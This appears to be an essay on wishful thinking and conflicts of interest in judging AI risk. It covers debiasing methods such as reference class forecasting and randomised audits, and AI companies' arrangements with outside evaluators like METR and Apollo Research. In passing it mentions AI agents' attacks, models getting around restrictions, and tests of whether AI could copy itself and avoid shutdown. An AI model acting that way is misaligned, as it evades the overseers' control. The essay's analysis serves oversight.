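Like most warnings, Amodei's essay mixes evidence that others can examine with claims they must take on trust. METR had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, so readers can judge that part of the argument without knowing about his shares. His statement that AI is starting to improve itself at Anthropic depends more on evidence only the company can see, and readers can reasonably trust it less than the same statement from someone with nothing to sell.

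Self-interest is also too easy to find. When Amodei warns about AI, critics can say that he is advertising its power. If he had called it harmless, they could have said that he was protecting his sales. Since the theory fits both statements and gives no reason to expect one over the other, his warning doesn't support it. Karpf partly concedes this when he says that nobody can read the essay neutrally, because people who trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in it and people who think he is a huckster will see more salesmanship.

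There are also financial interests on both sides of the AI safety debate. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups were promoting claims that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. They had their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated.

A charge of self-interest is useful when it predicts something that sincere belief does not. Karpf comes close to such a prediction when he says that Anthropic favours rules that give it an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests that it already runs. But a company that sincerely thought the tests necessary would also adopt them first and then want others to follow. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that is much harder on it than on its rivals. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in November might be such a rule if they slowed the leading company most,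 but they might instead protect its lead.

### Wishful reassurance and wishful fear

Some people accuse the other side of fooling itself rather than lying. Those who worry about AI often say that people who don't are avoiding an unbearable thought. Believing that AI is safe brings relief, and it also lets someone with a sick relative keep hoping that AI will find a cure. The ostrich effect, one of the biases Roy-Stang and Davies list, could help protect such a belief.

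Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is an obvious target for such arguments. They write for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, and few people would want to believe that about their own job. They complain that their critics share no standard argument or single text, which leaves them nothing definite to answer. This belief may be convenient for them, but readers can check it by looking for such a text, as they would need to do whoever made the complaint.

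Alexander himself suggests a financial motive. After naming Hinton and Bengio, he mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun, who shared their award, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. But LeCun was dismissing the danger years before he founded that company. The argument that Amodei didn't invent his fear for money therefore also applies to LeCun's lack of worry.

Critics accuse people who believe AI is dangerous of needing the danger to be real, because their jobs, friendships and reputations depend on it. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere, but doesn't see their sincerity as a reason for anyone else to believe them. He writes that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a social and intellectual movement that has discussed the dangers of AI for many years. If so, the worries of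 a hundred members may reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgments. This doesn't apply to the many researchers in the surveys who have no connection with the movement.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) made a similar accusation, complaining that some people think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way and that the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He feared AI himself but thought that many others who feared it had reasoned badly.

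There is little direct evidence for either accusation. If group loyalty sustains the fear, people who drift away from the group should become less worried than those who stay, even if both see the same evidence. Some former believers describe their old fears as a product of their social circle. Their accounts deserve attention because they experienced the pressure themselves. But people who have changed their minds have a reason to see their earlier belief as a psychological problem, and those who used to dismiss the danger can explain their earlier calm the same way.

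Arguments about character can also displace arguments about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) wrote that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. According to Alexander, Pinker had denied making personal attacks and said that he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Doomerism could be right and still be counterproductive, since a true warning can lead people to do something stupid.

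### Enthusiasts who became afraid

By the table's logic, a warning should count most when the speaker would have preferred not to give it. Yudkowsky set out around 2000 to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and later concluded that it would probably kill everyone. Hinton spent his career on the technology he now fears. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei, then a biologist, took up AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up cures.

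These people had every reason to look for flaws in the case for danger, so wishful thinking does not easily explain their change of mind. Their hopes when they changed their minds matter more than their current ones. Yudkowsky has since spent over twenty years warning about AI, so his original change of mind is better evidence than his continued fear.

The testimony of enthusiasts who became afraid has limits. Those persuaded by the same argument, like members of one movement, are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Converts also make good stories, so if 30 out of 1,000 enthusiasts became afraid, journalists might interview them and never speak to the other 970, some of whom may have studied the arguments just as carefully. And a sincere fear that goes against someone's own interests can still be wrong, as some fears about recombinant DNA research seem to have been.

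### Fearing AI while trusting oneself

Someone can sincerely think that AI is very dangerous and still be wishful about their own ability to handle it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described a grave danger and also said he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". In November he rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small.

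He is surely right that choices matter. But people tend to be overconfident about dangers they think they control, as McKenna's study of drivers suggests. Suppose an executive thinks that powerful AI would cause a catastrophe half the time without good safeguards, and that his company's safeguards have a 90% chance of working. He would then put the overall risk at 5%. If the safeguards really have a 60% chance of working, the risk is 20%, four times his estimate, even though he judged the danger without safeguards correctly. He would still count as worried in a survey that asked only whether AI could be catastrophic.

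A commenter in *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mocked Amodei's confidence that humanity will pull through at the last minute, as Inspector Clouseau does. The joke has a serious basis, since people who look back at past threats to humanity's survival will always find that humanity survived, because otherwise nobody would be left to look back.

The same issue divides people who agree that AI is dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause. If that proves impossible, he wants safety-conscious companies to get as far ahead as possible, pause for as long as their lead allows to do safety research, and release their AI just before less careful rivals catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that this amounts to saying that AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues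 in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

Alexander calls his own plan dangerous, and it doesn't depend on optimism. If a careful company would succeed 40% of the time and a careless one 20%, it is better for the careful one to be ahead, even though disaster is the more likely result in both cases. Wishful thinking is more likely to affect judgments about which company is careful. If the heads of five companies each believe that theirs would handle superhuman AI best, at least four are wrong, and each has a flattering and profitable reason to keep building it.

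Such a belief also makes it easy to overlook a drawback of staying ahead, which is that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Amodei acknowledges this effect but thinks that Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall. He adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would offer little protection against wishful thinking, because an executive prone to it would most want to keep believing that AI can be built safely.

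## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

An executive who wants to keep building AI may be less likely than others to notice that this wish affects his estimate of its dangers. Most remedies therefore change the question he answers, the evidence he starts from, or who makes the estimate, instead of relying on him to notice the bias.

The easiest way to reduce the bias is to change the question. In laboratory experiments, people's hopes affected their predictions much more than their judgments of likelihood, so a board should ask its engineers how probable a stated failure is rather than whether the model is safe. Paying people for accuracy helped only when they could check more evidence, so a bonus will do little unless the engineers also get time to run more tests.

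Murphy and Matthews propose replacing a single guess about a risk with answers to smaller questions. To estimate how likely an AI system is to discriminate, for example, staff would record whether anyone has tested it for bias, whether the application is new, and how often such incidents have happened before. The full list has 64 factors. Murphy and Matthews support the idea with research on other kinds of judgment, and they designed their list of risks for ordinary businesses that use AI, not companies that build it. Their method also adds the scores together, so many reassuring answers could outweigh one very alarming answer.

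### Forecasting from similar projects

Planners can base their estimates on what happened to similar projects instead of on the details of their own. The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed this idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky into a method called reference class forecasting. In 2002 he and two colleagues reported that rail projects had cost on average 45% more than planned, and roads 20% more. Overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, so planners had apparently learned little from them.

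Flyvbjerg later calculated how much British planners should add to their estimates. Half of the past rail projects had overrun by 40% or less, and 80% had overrun by 57% or less. Planners in Edinburgh had put the basic cost of a proposed tram line at £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies, or 25%. Most past rail projects had overrun by more than that. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the planners needed

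£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The UK Treasury introduced similar corrections for public projects in 2003. Its guidance suggested adding up to 24% to the cost of a standard building, and up to 200% for developing new equipment. Planners could add less if they showed that they had dealt with the usual causes of overruns, so their optimism could still bias the estimate.

These corrections work whatever caused the low estimates. Flyvbjerg thinks many planners deliberately underestimate costs to get their projects approved, and adding 57% corrects these estimates as well as wishful ones. But a promoter who expects the Treasury to add 50% can start with a lower figure.

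No randomised trial seems to have tested the method on large projects. The closest evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Researchers gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training, which included looking for comparable past cases. In each of the four years, the trained volunteers scored 6% to 11% better on accuracy than the untrained ones. The training also covered other techniques, so looking for past cases may explain only part of the improvement.

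When a technology has no close precedent, the forecast depends mostly on what people compare it with. NASA officials, for instance, wouldn't accept earlier rockets as a comparison for the space shuttle. The choice is much wider for advanced AI, so optimists and pessimists can each pick a comparison that suits them. An optimist can compare it with earlier inventions that people feared, none of which wiped out humanity, while a pessimist can compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, since many animals died out after humans reached their continent.

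Forecasters can limit this bias by choosing several comparisons before they calculate anything and publishing the result for each. For catastrophic AI risk, the results would probably differ too much to support a useful estimate. The method is more useful for smaller events that have a record, such as a company's earlier models getting around restrictions in their first months of use.

### Changing who pays the assessor

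Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. The researchers chose these plants' auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

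Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings of particulates, a kind of air pollution, were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central pay | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share to roughly 5%. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

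Under the usual system, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, despite rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical plant, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

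All the changes applied to every plant in the new system, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, so the trial mainly shows how to make reports more honest, rather than how to make beliefs more accurate. Wishes can influence predictions more easily than pollution readings, and who pays for a prediction also seems to matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies plausibly had more business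 at stake.

### Making opponents work together

In an experiment reported in 1997, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff assigned students at random to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. The students predicted what a judge would award and then tried to agree on a settlement. Plaintiffs' predictions were about $22,000 higher than defendants', although both sides had read the same case and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When the researchers told students about this bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to about $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

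This is a better test of wish-fulfilment bias than the Gujarat trial, because chance determined what each student wanted. A company could copy it cheaply by having the people who write a risk report make the best case that their model is dangerous, and its critics could make the best case that the model is safe. The effect might be smaller, though, because the students had held their positions for less than an hour, while many people who argue about AI have held theirs for years.

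The 2024 adversarial collaboration on AI risk brought worried people and sceptics together for weeks, but their estimates of catastrophe remained almost as far apart as before. It did help them state their disagreements more precisely. Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the organisers estimated that answering even this question would close only a small part of the gap.

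The result makes it unlikely that the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. It can't show whether wishes sustained the disagreement, because the participants' jobs, friends and reputations stayed the same. Researchers could investigate this by randomly assigning each participant a side to argue, as in the lawsuit experiment. If people who argued for danger gave higher anonymous risk estimates afterwards, that would suggest that having a side to defend can change a person's beliefs about AI risk.

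Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to resist wishful thinking, but not when the forecast concerns human extinction. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to solve this problem by rewarding participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought if the other forecasters think carefully and independently, but if they all share the same hope, it encourages forecasts that reflect that hope.

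### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Six people from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, received what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

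The arrangement largely meets that standard. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment at Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models. METR seeks donations for its work, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026.

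Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic soon used this power to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including at least one that was inconvenient for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in July.

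METR had less freedom two months earlier, when it tested the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR (2026) approved the final text. METR also relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied.

Like the auditors in the Gujarat trial, METR is paid independently of the company it evaluates, but its work at Anthropic lacks random assignment, rechecks and pay for accuracy. Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, whereas the Gujarat plants couldn't dismiss their auditors. AI companies also supply the access and free computing that METR uses in its evaluations. This may influence an evaluator much as a fee would, since one that annoys the companies could lose the means to do its job.

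OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The other terms vary:

- **Transluce** takes no payment for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve its staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
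- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
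- **Goodfire** works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make training safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- **METR** can set its own priorities in examining one large training run for misaligned behaviour.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

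OpenAI also chose its assessors instead of having them assigned at random. But it has several, so they could check each other's work. Apollo and METR, for example, both want to know whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a model that misbehaves, and they could examine the same records separately. Their agreements give them different tasks, however, so this would require a further agreement with OpenAI.

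The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the usual system in Gujarat. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, does not specify who may redact or delay the auditors' findings.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Unlike a voluntary audit, a legally required one can't be cancelled by a developer that dislikes the auditor's questions. But audits in Gujarat were compulsory too, and many of their readings were still false. Illinois could have the same problem if developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits. The state could instead collect the fees, assign the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat some of the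 tests. It would also need to see the full reports, since developers will presumably want to keep trade secrets out of the public versions.

Random assignment needs a supply of qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models. If the same few people assess every company, assigning them at random won't achieve much.

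### Evaluators' own hopes and fears

Evaluators who take no money from developers may still share their hopes, and an evaluator might find it hard to conclude that a friend is building something that could kill everyone. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a building that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail a similar test.

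Evaluators can also have reasons to find danger. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs testing it. Donors are more likely to support the tests if they think the danger is real, so an evaluator that reported little risk year after year might struggle to raise money. METR has nevertheless agreed with Anthropic more than once that the risk of catastrophe was low, which is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind.

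Central pay wouldn't remove these hopes and fears. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, so an auditor's outlook could have little effect on the result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can examine it. That would allow more rechecks, but companies say they need secrecy to protect their research.

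When evidence has to stay private, a company could show it to two teams, one that expects AI to be dangerous and one that doesn't. Each team would estimate the probability of the same specified failures before talking to the other. Estimates of 3% and 2% would suggest that the teams' outlook matters little, while estimates of 20% and 0.1% would show the company's board that the result depends mostly on which team it asks.
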